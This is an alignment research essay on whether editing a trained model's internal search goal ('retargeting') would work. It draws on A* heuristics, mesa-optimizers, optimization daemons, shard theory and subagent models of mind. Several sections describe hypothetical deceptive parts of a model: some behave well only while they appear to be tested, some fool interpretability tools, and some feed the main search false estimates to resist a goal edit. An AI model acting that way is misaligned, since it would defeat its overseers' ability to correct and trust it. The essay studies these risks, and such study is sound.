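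The proof, which Goldberg and Harrelson give in *Computing the Shortest Path*, replaces each road's length with an adjusted length:

*c*′(*x*, *y*) = *c*(*x*, *y*) − *h*(*x*) + *h*(*y*).

Consistency guarantees that no adjusted length is negative. Along any route from S to N, the estimates for the places in between cancel, so the adjusted total is the real length minus *h*(S) plus *h*(N). Here that adds −2 + 6 = 4 to every route, so the two routes of 4 and 6 become 8 and 10, and the shorter route remains shorter.

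The adjusted distance from S to any place *n* is *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*) − *h*(S), so picking the place with the lowest *f* is the same as picking the one with the lowest adjusted distance. This is Dijkstra's algorithm, which always expands the nearest place it hasn't yet expanded. When it picks N, every other open route is at least as long as the route to N, and can't become shorter later because no lengths are negative. A* therefore returns the best route.

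The proof applies only if the search continues until it picks N, and the old heuristic can delay that for a long time. On this map the delay is two extra expansions, but on a large one the search might first explore a wide region around the old goal. A model with a fixed budget could run out of computation before it reached anything useful. The proof doesn't cover the best route found by then, which the old heuristic distorts. Whether or not the search finishes, the heuristic doesn't oppose the new goal, since its estimates don't change in response to what the search does.

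As with inner calls, a change of destination is the easier case. Suppose engineers keep N as the destination, along with the estimates that were correct for it, but change what counts as cost, so that the road A–N now costs 1 instead of 5. The best route is now S–A–N, at a cost of 2. A\* still estimates the remaining cost from A at 5, so it goes through B instead and returns S–B–N, at a cost of 4. The search finishes with the wrong answer because the estimate at A is no longer consistent. *Generalized Adaptive A\** (Sun, Koenig and Yeoh, 2008) explains that a consistent heuristic stays consistent when costs rise but may not when they fall, and gives a procedure that repairs the estimates before the next search. An alignment target would probably differ from the old goal in what it counts as good, so retargeting would be closer to this change in costs than to a change of destination.

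### What the old distances still reveal

Although the stored estimates mislead a search for N, they contain useful information about the map. On two-way roads, the distance between *x* and N must be at least the difference between their distances to O. Since N is 6 from O, the search can use |*h*(*x*) − 6| as its new estimate. This gives 4 for S, 5 for A, 6 for O, 2 for B and 0 for N. These are the exact distances to N, because each place lies on a shortest route between N and O. In general this calculation gives only a lower bound, but the bound is still consistent.

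Route planners use this method deliberately. Goldberg and Harrelson store every place's distance to a few landmarks and use those distances to estimate the distance to any destination. On a road map with 3 million points, their program typically examined about 10,000 points to find a route that passed through 1,000. *Memory-Based Heuristics for Explicit State Spaces* describes a related method that stores the true distances between some pairs of places. This method made searches 6 to 14 times faster than traditional heuristics, and kept most of the benefit of storing every distance while using under 1% of the memory. These results support Wentworth's claim that knowledge of an environment can serve many goals, even if it is stored as distances to one place.

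How much of the old guidance survives also depends on how far the goal has moved. *Speeding up Moving-Target Search* (Koenig, Likhachev and Sun, 2007) studies video game characters that chase a moving target. Its program subtracts the new goal's old estimate from every other estimate, and uses a general-purpose estimate wherever that is higher. The resulting estimates are consistent for the new goal, and the program was faster than running a separate A* search each time. In a chase, the target moves only a short way between searches, so the subtraction removes little. On the map with O and N, the same subtraction would make the estimates for S, A, O and B negative, and the search would rely entirely on the general-purpose estimate.

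In all these programs, a person added the step that converts old distances into new estimates. Changing a network's goal doesn't add such a step, so the network would need to have learned one already. Designers choose what to store according to whether the goal will vary. In *Abstraction-Based Heuristics with True Distance Computations*, Felner, Barer and colleagues contrast stored true distances, which suit problems without a fixed goal, with pattern databases, the usual form of stored heuristic for puzzles. Training that varied the goal would similarly reward a network for storing its knowledge in a form that works for any goal.

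### Whether a retargeted model could compete

The commenter who raised Stockfish thought a retargeted model would be too weak to matter, even if it pursued the right goal. A model might have a concept of human values but be bad at predicting how its actions would affect them in the long run, because training never required such predictions. It would then lose to models that had kept the goals their heuristics were suited to. The commenter expected a large gap because heuristics tend to multiply a search's speed rather than add to it. If three heuristics each make a search ten times faster, losing all three makes it a thousand times slower.

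The commenter's example was sorting a list. Shuffling 20 items until they happen to fall in order takes more than 10^18 shuffles on average, while quicksort, which repeatedly splits the list into smaller and larger items, takes about 70 comparisons. The example shows how much a method can gain by exploiting the structure of a problem, but it fits the argument poorly. Quicksort takes the rule for comparing items as an input, so the same program can sort by price or by weight, and it keeps its advantage when the goal changes. The size of a speed-up therefore doesn't show whether retargeting would destroy it.

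Wentworth accepted that most tasks have heuristics that make specialised systems much faster, but replied that such systems would not be generally intelligent, and that most of the extreme risk comes from systems that are. The commenter answered that general intelligence doesn't mean equal skill at everything. Humans, for example, are much better at pursuing status than at building large cubes of iron. The commenter also expected general AIs to do much of their work by training specialised tools. An AI retargeted to human values would then face the same problem its makers had faced, because tools are easy to train on something measurable but hard to train on human values.

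Another commenter in the thread suggested that if engineers had tools good enough to retarget one model, they could probably retarget all the models that mattered, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. The Stockfish commenter thought efficiency would matter even under moderate competition, and compared the gap to having only support vector machines, an older kind of machine learning, while a rival has the methods that train modern neural networks. The proposal depends on every relevant developer cooperating, and nobody in the exchange had measured whether the efficiency gap would be as large as the objection requires.

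The weakness might also be temporary. Adaptive A*, the method that Koenig and Sun and colleagues extended, improves its heuristic after every search. For each place it expanded, it replaces the old estimate with the length of the whole route minus the distance from the start to that place. A search can therefore build up heuristics for its current goal from its own results, without retraining. The commenter who had discussed the value of choosing among proposals similarly argued that, on harder, unfamiliar problems, a system has to find good heuristics by experimenting, and that general planning is good for deciding which experiments to run. How much the weakness matters depends largely on how long this takes and what the model does in the meantime, since the early searches still use the old estimates.

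Another suggestion was to use the interpretability tools without making the edit. If engineers could see the search and its goal, they could restart training, steer it towards the goal they wanted, and check which goal had formed before continuing. New heuristics would then develop to serve that goal. This avoids leaving behind heuristics that serve the old goal, but it again relies on training to instil the new one.

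### Changing the goal with a prompt

A commenter had repeated Shah's point that search is inefficient compared with heuristics. Thane Ruthenis thought this looked ironic after OpenAI introduced its o-series, models that use extra computation to reason before they answer. He argued that the objection had only ever applied to generating many candidates and discarding the bad ones, which machine learning researchers were now enthusiastic about doing. If progress continued in this way, much of a system's ability would come from a search that people could retarget by changing one small part, either the prompt or the program that scores the answers. But Ruthenis still expected many learned algorithms to be much messier.

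Shah did not change his mind. He had long expected early powerful AIs to be expensive to run, and he saw "a world of difference" between a model that does better by thinking longer and one with an explicitly represented goal that engineers can replace. He seriously doubted that the first AIs to transform the world would have such a goal, and was unsure about later superintelligence. He agreed that people could easily retarget near-future systems with a prompt, but noted that this was already true of any chatbot. If it stayed true up to superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment was not a problem after all. He considered that plausible, but assumed there was a problem to solve when he assessed plans such as retargeting.

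A model may follow prompts because its top-level target is to do what its users ask, or because doing so serves some other goal. Either could explain its obedience on ordinary tasks, so a successful prompt doesn't show that anyone has replaced the top-level target. Replacing the program that scores the answers has a different limitation, the one Shah started with. The new scoring program can choose only among the answers the model proposes. If training taught the model to propose answers that did well under the old scoring, the best answer for the new goal may never be among them.

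## The view that a nested optimizer can have goals of its own

Unlike a heuristic or a stored routine, a part of the model that runs its own search can find new ways to reach its objective when conditions change. If the model stores that objective separately from the top-level target, replacing the target leaves the part still optimizing for its old objective.

*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) calls the general problem subsystem alignment. Any intelligent agent consists of simpler parts, and those parts can work against each other, so the agent can have adversaries inside it as well as in its environment. Subsystem alignment means building the agent to prevent this.

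A deliberately crude agent with two parts illustrates the danger. The epistemic part forms beliefs, and its only goal is accuracy. The instrumental part chooses actions and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. Suppose the agent has to keep a house warm. The instrumental part can raise the estimated temperature by running the heating or by holding a match under the thermometer. If it is much more capable than the epistemic part, it may find a trick like the match that the epistemic part fails to detect, and the agent will then count a cold house as a success.

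Rohin Shah discussed this design in a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an earlier version of the same argument on LessWrong. He thought its bigger flaw was that the epistemic part can't observe what the agent does. If it could see the match, it could discount the thermometer reading.

Another reader asked how an epistemic part could be too strong. Garrabrant answered that it could put a small error into its beliefs to trick the parts that rely on them into giving it more control. It could then use that control to make the world easier to predict. In the house, it might lock the occupants out because they make the temperature erratic by opening windows. Pursuing accuracy can also do harm without trickery. Another commenter pointed out that a self-driving car may not know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour usually injures or kills, but it should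 not collect data to find out.

Demski and Garrabrant call the design unrealistic, and Garrabrant expected real systems to fail in less tidy ways, with parts pursuing goals that no programmer had specified. The design serves mainly to argue for robustness to relative scale, meaning that an agent should not depend on its parts being about equally capable. Generative adversarial networks lack this robustness. In these, a generator produces fake images, a detector tries to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns from the detector's outputs. If the detector becomes too good, it rejects every fake, and the generator gets no information about what to improve.

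*On heterogeneous objectives*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses the same networks to make nearly the opposite point. It argues that they can be useful even though their two parts optimize different objectives and no explicit goal governs the whole. Both points are correct, because the conflict between the parts does no harm while they stay in balance. But engineers can monitor that balance because they know about both parts, and they couldn't do this with an optimizer that formed without their knowledge.

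### Why an agent would have conflicting parts

Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why conflicting parts might arise, which they label subgoals, pointers and search.

An agent may have to split a task into subgoals to solve it efficiently. An agent that builds houses might start a sub-agent for the stairs, and if the sub-agent cares only about stairs, it may ruin the house. An agent that wants to save the world might start a sub-agent to make money and get back plans that look purely commercial but would destroy the world for extra profit. Each subgoal therefore needs to refer back to the main goal, so that the sub-agent cares about stairs only as part of a house. Demski and Garrabrant treat this deference to the main goal as a design requirement that an agent can fail to meet, while Wentworth and Lorell later argued that it is part of what makes something a subgoal.

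Pointing a sub-agent back to the main agent's goal is difficult because the sub-agent can't be given the whole goal. The main agent split the task to hand over a smaller problem, and a stairs-builder with the complete goal would be a second house-builder. So the sub-agent works towards a stand-in, such as the main agent's approval of its stairs. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to tell a part to "do X" without in effect telling it to convince the wider system that it is doing X. This problem is a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become unreliable once something optimizes for it.

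They think both problems may be solvable for parts that people design entirely, and for subgoals that an AI sets explicitly. Search is harder to control, because a system that tries many solutions and keeps the best may end up with a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective has to be easier to pursue than the original one, because repeating the same search would gain nothing. A process that selects for good pizza might therefore produce an optimizer whose objective is to knead dough. That objective approximates the original one only as well as a heuristic would, but the optimizer searches for ways to achieve it.

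### Optimization daemons

Demski and Garrabrant credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where they worked, with noting this problem earlier, when it was known as "optimization daemons". Arbital's *Optimization daemons* uses the term for an optimizer that emerges when a system is put under heavy optimization pressure. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital article to about 2016 and traces a similar idea to an online discussion that Wei Dai started in 2003.

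Arbital's main example is natural selection, which produced brains because their goals correlated with reproduction. Brains then began to share ideas, their abilities grew very quickly, and the correlation weakened. Something similar might happen inside an AI that heavily optimizes one of its own components. The component could become an optimizer for some quantity that used to correlate with the amount of free memory, and then take over the AI.

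According to Arbital, preventing this requires at least one of four conditions to hold wherever optimization takes place. The optimization pressure could be too weak to create a daemon, or the space of possible solutions could be too limited to contain one. The AI could understand the problem well enough to avoid creating daemons. Or it could create only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties, including its off switch.

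### What kind of subagent the argument assumes

Shah also objected more generally that *Subsystem Alignment* seemed to assume that subagents have long-term goals, which bring them into competition. A subagent could instead pursue its goal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only its normal strategies. He gave his own writing as an example. When he writes a post, he aims to make it good and seldom considers how it serves his wider goals, but he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as far as possible. He wasn't sure why, but suggested that he might check unfamiliar strategies against his wider goals, or that the goal of writing a post might already include a time limit.

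Demski and Garrabrant considered parts that search for ways to build stairs without caring about stairs. They replied that powerful optimizers have an incentive to become agentic, because acting on the world helps with most objectives. This is a reason to worry about parts that are already powerful, but it gives much less reason to think that a part which spends a few milliseconds choosing a petrol station would start to plan for its own future.

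The commenter nostalgebraist doubted that even a very intelligent part would necessarily be dangerous. One model he worked on could only choose which of several items to show a user. He argued that a superhuman AI in the same position could do little harm because its output had so little influence. Another commenter replied that a part given only some of the goal will get things wrong however intelligent it is. These claims concern different harms. A narrow output limits how much a part can work against the main search, but a wrong ranking of items still distorts the result.

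It is unclear how far nostalgebraist's reassurance extends to optimizers that form inside a neural network. He could restrict his model's output because he had designed the system around it. In a trained network, nobody chooses the channels between the parts. One part may influence another through thousands of numbers, and engineers would have to work out what those numbers do before they could call the channel narrow.

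### Three objectives in one maze

*Alignment Problems All the Way Down* (2022) extends the vocabulary of Hubinger and colleagues to an optimizer that a mesa-optimizer creates while it runs. Outer alignment is level 0 and inner alignment is level 1. Level 2 alignment means that the new optimizer's objective matches the mesa-objective.

In the post's main example, an agent learns to leave mazes that always have their exit at the point (10, 10). It learns to head for that point, and then creates a route-finder that simply gets as far as possible from the start. If *p* is the agent's position, there are three objectives:

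| Optimizer | Objective |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Minimize the distance from *p* to the exit |
| The trained agent | Minimize the distance from *p* to (10, 10) |
| The route-finder the agent creates | Maximize the distance from *p* to (0, 0) |

Suppose each training maze is a square with corners at (0, 0) and (10, 10). All three objectives then have the same target point, so training can't distinguish them. In a larger maze that extends to (20, 20) and has its exit at (0, 20), the target is (0, 20) under gradient descent's objective, (10, 10) under the agent's and (20, 20) under the route-finder's.

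If engineers retarget the agent from (10, 10) to the exit, the effect depends on whether the agent keeps its old route-finder. If it does, and follows the routes without checking where they lead, it walks to (20, 20), as it did before the edit. If it instead creates a new route-finder for each maze, it might reach the exit, but only if it gives the route-finder a suitable objective.

The post also describes a large language model that learns to classify scientific papers. One part of it writes summaries and creates another optimizer to put equations into words. This optimizer might produce descriptions that the summarizer will accept instead of true ones. Or it might aim at something unrelated, such as the longest possible text, and give good descriptions until the summarizer depends on it. The author thought this scenario would require the model to have some control over its own training.

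### The argument from middling competence

Mesa-optimizers of intermediate capability are the dangerous ones, because they can create another optimizer but can't align it, or don't realise that creating it is a bad idea. Very weak ones can't create another optimizer at all. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* accepts that very capable optimizers have every reason not to create a powerful rival, since they could make sure that anything they created shared their objective. Because competence probably grows during training, a model might pass through the intermediate range before becoming very capable.

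The author thought it incredibly unlikely that a network would build the new optimizer out of its own weights or within a single pass, and more likely that it would do so if people let it write and run programs, which developers now do routinely. These programs can keep running after the computation that produced them ends, and editing the model's weights doesn't change them.

The argument assumes that skill at aligning optimizers eventually catches up with skill at building them. Its own comparison suggests this could take a long time, since people often gain the power to create a technology before the wisdom to control it. If alignment is much harder than construction, most systems that anyone will want to retarget could fall within the "middling" range of competence.

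The post concluded that developers should avoid mesa-optimizers instead of trying to align them. One commenter said this meant not building artificial general intelligence. Another called it a "fabricated option", because models that optimize will be more powerful and more useful than models that don't. In 2023, the author called the post "pretty confused and confusing" in an added note, and agreed that avoiding mesa-optimizers now sounded like never building powerful AI. The note withdraws the recommendation but gives no reason to think that level 2 misalignment can't happen, though the post had argued only that it was plausible.

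### Making alignment hereditary

A commenter under the post proposed that solutions to inner alignment should be "hereditary". The model would create new optimizers using a technique that gives each one the base objective and teaches it the same technique. The author replied that a model with the right objective might still have a faulty optimization process and create a misaligned optimizer by mistake, most likely in the middle of training. The commenter agreed that hereditary alignment is hard, but saw no reason to think avoiding all mesa-optimization would be easier.

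The technique has to be very reliable if the chain is long. If each optimizer passes on its objective correctly 99% of the time, and failures are independent, a chain of 100 succeeds only about 37% of the time. A check that catches and repairs errors would improve these odds.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger considers a model that has learned a learning procedure of its own, which searches for a policy that does well on some measure. Hubinger points out that even if developers can somehow guarantee that the model has the right objective and isn't deceiving them, the guarantee doesn't cover the policy this procedure finds, because an aligned objective doesn't make the search process aligned. The developers would have to "forward" the guarantee from the original training to the learning inside the model. Conversely, a deceptive model could deliberately search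 in a way that tends to find policies aligned with itself.

Retargeting gives engineers a similar guarantee. If it works, they know the main search's goal because they put it there. None of these authors examines what happens to nested optimizers after retargeting. The following analysis of three cases extends their arguments to that question, and none of them has defended it.

### An optimizer that formed under the old target

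A nested optimizer could already exist when the engineers make their edit. This requires training to have favoured a part with its own search and objective, rather than a heuristic, a stored routine or an inner call that takes its goal from the main search. The part's objective need only have helped the model do well in training.

In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano suspected that daemons would disappear if training selected only for computational efficiency. A part with some other goal might predict well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive, but a smaller circuit could predict well without this reasoning. Christiano did not expect this argument to settle the matter in practice, because nearly all realistic training also favours simple solutions. Hubinger later offered a theoretical counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). It assumes that search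 is the most efficient way to solve the task. Vendrov disputes that assumption in arguing against inner search.

Christiano's argument also applies only to parts that perform well as a means to something else. Suppose the delivery van's network, while its target was to arrive early, developed a part that searches for petrol stations with short queues. Short queues lead to good performance, so this part has no roundabout reasoning to cut out. It may even be more efficient, since comparing queues takes less computation than working out how each stop affects the whole journey.

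The part's objective survives the edit if the network stores it in the part itself instead of having the part read it from the main search each time, the engineers leave it alone, and the main search keeps using the part. When the target changes from time to fuel, the part will still recommend stations with short queues, even if the van burns several extra litres to reach them. If one station closes, the part will find another with a short queue, which a stored list couldn't do. The distortion is therefore more persistent than one caused by a stored routine. The part is responding to the closed station, not to the engineers, so this isn't yet opposition. The main search can still reject the part's suggestions if it has alternatives to compare them with.

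Aligning subagents with the main search before the edit does not guarantee that they will adopt the new target. Arbital's condition that subagents share all the AI's goals could hold in either of two designs. Each subagent could store its own copy of the goal, or it could look the goal up where the main search stores it. Editing the goal there redirects the subagents that look it up, but those with their own copies keep the old goal and become misaligned. If the goal never changed during training, both designs would have behaved identically, so training would not have favored the one that retargeting requires. Hereditary alignment has the same problem if each optimizer passes on its objective by copying it, because a more reliable technique would also preserve the old target more reliably.

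### An optimizer that the search creates for the new target

The retargeted search may create an optimizer that doesn't share its new goal. For this to happen, the search must be able to build optimizers, for example by writing programs or training models, and must predict that the new one will help. It must also either give the optimizer the wrong objective or fail to detect the other goals it pursues.

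Jessica Taylor (2017), in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, explains why a sensible agent might rely on an optimizer with different goals. An agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune could simulate an alien civilisation and ask it for a design. The aliens might offer a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots to serve their own ends. If the agent could learn everything the aliens know, it could choose the best design without their advice. In Taylor's formal example, the agent can't do this. It can check that a design works but can't find a working one, so it accepts one that works and also serves the aliens. She thought that an idealized agent should be able to extract the relevant knowledge, because the simulation runs inside it. A commenter suspected that extracting this knowledge might conflict with running efficiently.

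An optimizer created in this way after the edit never had the old target, so its misalignment isn't a failure of propagation. But the edit could make such misalignment more frequent. Training under the old target would have penalised the van's network whenever it delegated part of the journey with a misleading measure of speed. The network may never have had to find a good measure of fuel use, and might delegate a search for the shortest route when a longer one with fewer hills burns less. A model that had become very good at delegating could therefore become only moderately good at it again when its target changes.

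The new optimizer's goal will last only if the optimizer outlives the task it was created for and the main search doesn't correct or replace it. Time limits and restricted actions of the kind Shah described would end many such optimizers before they mattered. Finding misaligned optimizers would also help the main search, since they interfere with its new target. Taylor's *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (2017) models an agent as a tree, with a goal at the top and layers of subagents with subgoals beneath it. The goal can become corrupted at every level. Taylor argues that an efficient agent will spend some of its resources on preventing this, much as whales have defences against cancer.

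These defences could use a lot of resources. Taylor considers a society that spends 10% more on security at each level, from the world through nations and cities to individuals, and notes that total spending rises by much more than 10%. If the increases multiplied, ten levels would raise the total about 2.6 times. One commenter doubted that a well-constructed mind would need defences on this scale, because low-level systems in the human brain, such as the visual system, don't seem to attempt a takeover.

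### An optimizer that would resist the edit

An optimizer can keep its old objective without resisting anything. It can resist only if its search covers the edit or its consequences, so that it can predict that a new top-level target would make its own objective harder to reach. Its objective must also extend far enough into the future for this to matter, and it needs some influence over the main search, the engineers or later training. The part that looks for short queues has some influence over the main search, because its suggestions affect the route, but its search covers only petrol stations and its objective extends no further than the next stop. Shah's objection is strongest in this case, because a part with a brief task and few available actions has little to gain from resisting.

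Engineers can edit a stored copy of the weights while the model isn't running, so any resistance from a part inside it has to come before or after the edit. Beforehand, the part might produce misleading signals where interpretability tools examine the model, so that the engineers edit a goal that has little effect on behaviour. Afterwards, it might feed the main search false estimates, so that plans which serve the old target appear to serve the new one. The stronger part of Demski and Garrabrant's crude agent does this to the weaker part. Whether the old objective survives depends on whether the engineers find the part and whether the main search can check its estimates independently.

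Such a part could also pass the test for propagation. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mesa-optimizer that becomes aware of the process selecting it and performs well only so that it will be kept, while watching for signs that training has ended. A part using this strategy would serve the new target for as long as the engineers appeared to be testing it.

Demski and Garrabrant use a simplified problem to show why testing alone can't rule this out. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, and printing 0 would be a catastrophe. Let *W*(*p*) be the time before program *p* first prints 0, or infinity if it never does. Among programs of length *L*, let *BB*(*L*) be the largest finite value of *W*(*p*). To be certain that an arbitrary program of that length is safe, someone who can't understand the code has to watch it print 1 for *BB*(*L*) steps. This number grows faster than any computable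 function of *L*, so waiting that long is infeasible for long programs. Demski and Garrabrant add that the problem would be easy for someone who could examine the code.

Retargeting assumes that engineers have some of that ability, which puts them in a better position than testers who see only behaviour. But tools that can find the main search and its goal may still miss a smaller optimizer elsewhere in the network, especially if its objective doesn't match any concept the engineers thought to look for.

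Resistance might also come from a part that formed to protect the model. If a model had defences like those Taylor describes, they might compare each part's goal with a stored copy of the top-level target and correct any that differed. After retargeting, the main search's goal would differ from that copy, so the defences would restore the old target unless the engineers had also found and changed the copy.

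## The view that a mind is a coalition with no single target to change

A nested optimizer can work against the goal above it, but a model might have no overall goal. It could still contain a planner whose goal engineers could find and edit. But if the planner is only one of a coalition of influences on the model's behavior, the others will still affect what the model does after the edit.

Much of this view comes from attempts to understand people. Kaj Sotala's series *Multiagent Models of Mind* describes a mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no clear hierarchy. In his *Sequence introduction* (2019), Sotala accepts that treating a person as one agent with beliefs and goals is often useful, but he calls this a leaky abstraction because it hides details that affect behaviour and so sometimes fails.

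### A planner with few votes

In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), Sotala imagines a robot whose parts resemble those described by Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy. The robot learns from reward but can't safely learn about every danger by trial and error. It therefore remembers the situations that came before past disasters and uses them to train a fear model, which raises an alarm in similar situations. Subagents called managers learn which actions would set off the alarm and block them in advance. A default planner chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

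The subagents compete by voting. Each submits an item, such as an intention to make breakfast, to a shared workspace, and at every step the robot picks one item at random, with chances proportional to the votes. An intention leads to action only if it stays in the workspace for several steps. The planner has only a few votes. If it had two out of ten, and its intention had to be picked three times in a row with no votes from other subagents, the chance of success would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. Giving the planner a new goal would change what it votes for, but not its chance of winning alone.

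The planner therefore depends on support from other subagents, which an edit could remove. In Sotala's example, a manager subagent tries to stop a curious subagent from poking the hot stove. The manager learns to vote for the planner's intention to cook dinner, but only because this makes poking less likely to win the vote. If engineers retargeted the planner to clean windows, the manager might support that or some other distraction, whichever it expected to keep the robot's finger off the stove.

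Managers can also be hard to detect. Subagents can detect each other only through their effects on the workspace. A manager can block an action by voting for almost anything else, so the robot seems forgetful or uninterested instead of divided. It may also block thoughts about the action if those thoughts would set off the alarm. This interference counts as opposition because it changes with whatever the planner tries, though it may have been just as strong before the edit.

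### Why some subagents resist change

Sotala calls subagents that guard against past dangers "protectors". *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) gives the example of Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so he has a protector that makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he agrees to too much, so he develops another protector that keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised.

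Eric's planner might see that he could say no, but it has no direct access to what the protector is trying to prevent, and the protector can overrule it. Sotala argues that a mind changes a behaviour when the mind as a whole considers the new behaviour sufficiently likely to be better, no strongly weighted subagent blocks it, and the person has enough slack to try it. Replacing the planner's goal guarantees none of these conditions. Protectors can relax if the person goes back over the original memory and recognises that the danger has passed, but then they are responding to evidence about the danger, not to a new goal elsewhere in the mind.

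Sotala quotes an argument from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* for why minds might have evolved as coalitions. Minsky once kept himself working by imagining that a rival was about to solve his problem, which made him angry enough to stay awake. He asked why the part of him that wanted to work couldn't turn off the part that wanted to sleep. He answered that people who could do this would soon wear out their bodies, so evolution must have removed the direct connections. The same reasoning would apply to a trained network only if training penalized it for letting one part take control.

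The robot story is deliberately simplified, and Sotala notes that there is conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence for Internal Family Systems. The story shows that a purposeful mind could be organised this way, but not that any AI is. Sotala also chose to make the robot's planner weak. If the planner had nine votes out of ten, it would win three steps in a row 73% of the time, and retargeting it would change most of what the robot does.

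### Values that use the planner

Shard theory, developed by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, describes how rewards might shape values in people and trained networks. A value, or shard, is a set of influences on decisions. Past rewards have strengthened these influences, and particular situations activate them. Turner's example is someone who values candy. One influence makes the person reach for candy when they see it, and another makes them salivate when they are hungry and hear the word. When the person is very hungry and candy seems obtainable, a further influence makes a general planner look for a way to get some. Turner imagines the whole value might consist of a few thousand of these small influences.

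The planner here is much like Wentworth's general-purpose search, except that different shards call it in different situations, and no outermost call sets its goals. Shah had described a similar design to Wentworth, but shard theory also explains what determines the goals.

If engineers overwrite the planner's current goal, the next shard to call it will supply another. They could instead rewire the planner to pursue the new target regardless of which goal a shard supplies. The candy shard would then get useless plans, but the person would still reach for any candy in sight, because the shard influences that action without using the planner. If shards also help decide which plans the person carries out, they might reject the new plans, in which case the new target would have little effect on behaviour.

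Editing the shards directly might not be easy either. Turner points out that a person who stopped salivating at the word "candy" would still value candy in the ordinary sense. He means this as reassurance, because it suggests that an imperfectly specified value can still lead to roughly the right behaviour. But it also means that engineers could remove many of an old value's influences and still leave enough of it to affect behaviour.

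Shards may also act on each other. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this and starts out somewhere else, his other values will lead him to avoid the house and try to get rid of the anger. Similarly, if engineers gave one shard in a network a new target, and the network could predict when that shard would take control, its other shards might steer away from those situations. Such opposition would require the network to model its own future behaviour and plan around it.

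### How the planner might take over

Thane Ruthenis accepts much of this picture as a description of how values begin, but expects the planner to end up in charge. A long plan takes an agent through many situations, each of which activates different shards. If the candy shard starts a plan to walk to the shop, the plan may fail when passing the gym activates a health shard. To make plans that survive, the planner has to predict what the other shards will favor, so it needs an explicit description of what each values. It can then weigh these values against each other before the agent acts. Over time, the agent acts more on the planner's combined goal and less on whichever shard happens to be active.

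Ruthenis cites the human desire for consistency. People don't want to keep changing their minds about which career to follow or whom to marry, and anyone who describes the mind as separate reactions to separate situations has to explain why. This is fair evidence that people try to reconcile their values, but wanting to be consistent is different from having a single goal. The members of a coalition could also want to avoid changing course every week, because they all lose when the coalition abandons plans halfway.

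If Ruthenis is right, the result of retargeting depends on when engineers do it. Early on, the planner's goal is whatever a shard has just set, so an edit is unlikely to last. Once the agent acts mainly on a combined goal, that goal is worth editing. In between, the planner may still be inferring its goal from the shards. It could then treat the new target as a mistake in its description of what the agent values, and correct it.

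### A committee whose members each hold a veto

Economic theory offers a more exact version of the dispute between coalitions and single goals. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued for coalitions by pointing out that a system can avoid wasting resources without acting as if it maximizes a single utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The system can do this if it sometimes has no preference between two outcomes and keeps whichever it has. This contradicts the standard arguments that any system that avoids waste must act as if it maximizes such a function.

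Wentworth's example is an agent choosing pizza toppings. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and both toppings to either alone, but it won't swap either topping for the other. A committee of two would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushroom, and either could veto a change. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of outcomes, as long as they contain no cycles, though some preferences need more members than others. The argument concerns deterministic preferences, and he left open how to extend it to uncertainty.

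Markets behave like this too. Traders accept only exchanges that don't make them worse off, so a market doesn't take wealth from some traders to give to others. Its response to a new offer depends on which traders became rich earlier, even if prices are the same. In a network that worked like a market, training under the old target might have given most of the influence to the parts that served that target well. Retargeting one part wouldn't redistribute that influence.

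Suppose the committee has a pizza with pepperoni and mushrooms, and engineers retarget the pepperoni member so that it wants a pizza without mushrooms. The mushroom member vetoes their removal, so the pizza stays as it is. If the engineers instead make the pepperoni member want anchovies, the committee can add them, because nobody objects. The committee can therefore pursue the new target only where the unedited members don't object. The edited member can also veto changes that conflict with its new target, which could be useful if the engineers mainly want to prevent something.

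The argument shows that a committee could reproduce the system's choices, much as a utility function can summarise the choices of something that contains no such function. It doesn't show that engineers would find a committee inside a network. Wentworth did speculate that a full scan of a human brain would reveal several optimizers negotiating with each other rather than one, but that is a claim about mechanism and needs evidence beyond the theorem. A real coalition also doesn't need strict unanimity. One reader suggested that only some subagents are strong enough to block a given decision, so the group looks like a unanimous committee if one ignores the rest.

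### Members who gain by acting as one

Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth that these committees do waste something. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) illustrates the disagreement with vegetable trades. A system that refuses to give up one mushroom for one pepper should be willing to give up one pepper for two mushrooms, because making both trades would leave it with an extra mushroom. A market can refuse both trades and miss this gain, even though nobody can drain its resources.

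Wentworth and David Lorell developed the point in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Two people, John and David, share a pizza and are offered a randomly chosen replacement three times. They accept an offer only if both prefer it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. To make the contract fair to both, a random draw can decide whether each concession takes effect, with probabilities that leave the total chance of ending up with anchovy unchanged.

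The gain is easy to calculate if the pair start with a cheese pizza and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five kinds. There are then 125 possible sequences of offers. The chance of anchovy stays the same if John's concession always takes effect and David's takes effect with probability 7/9. The last two columns show how many times in 125 the pair would end up with each pizza on average.

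| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 29 | 35 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 61 | 61 |

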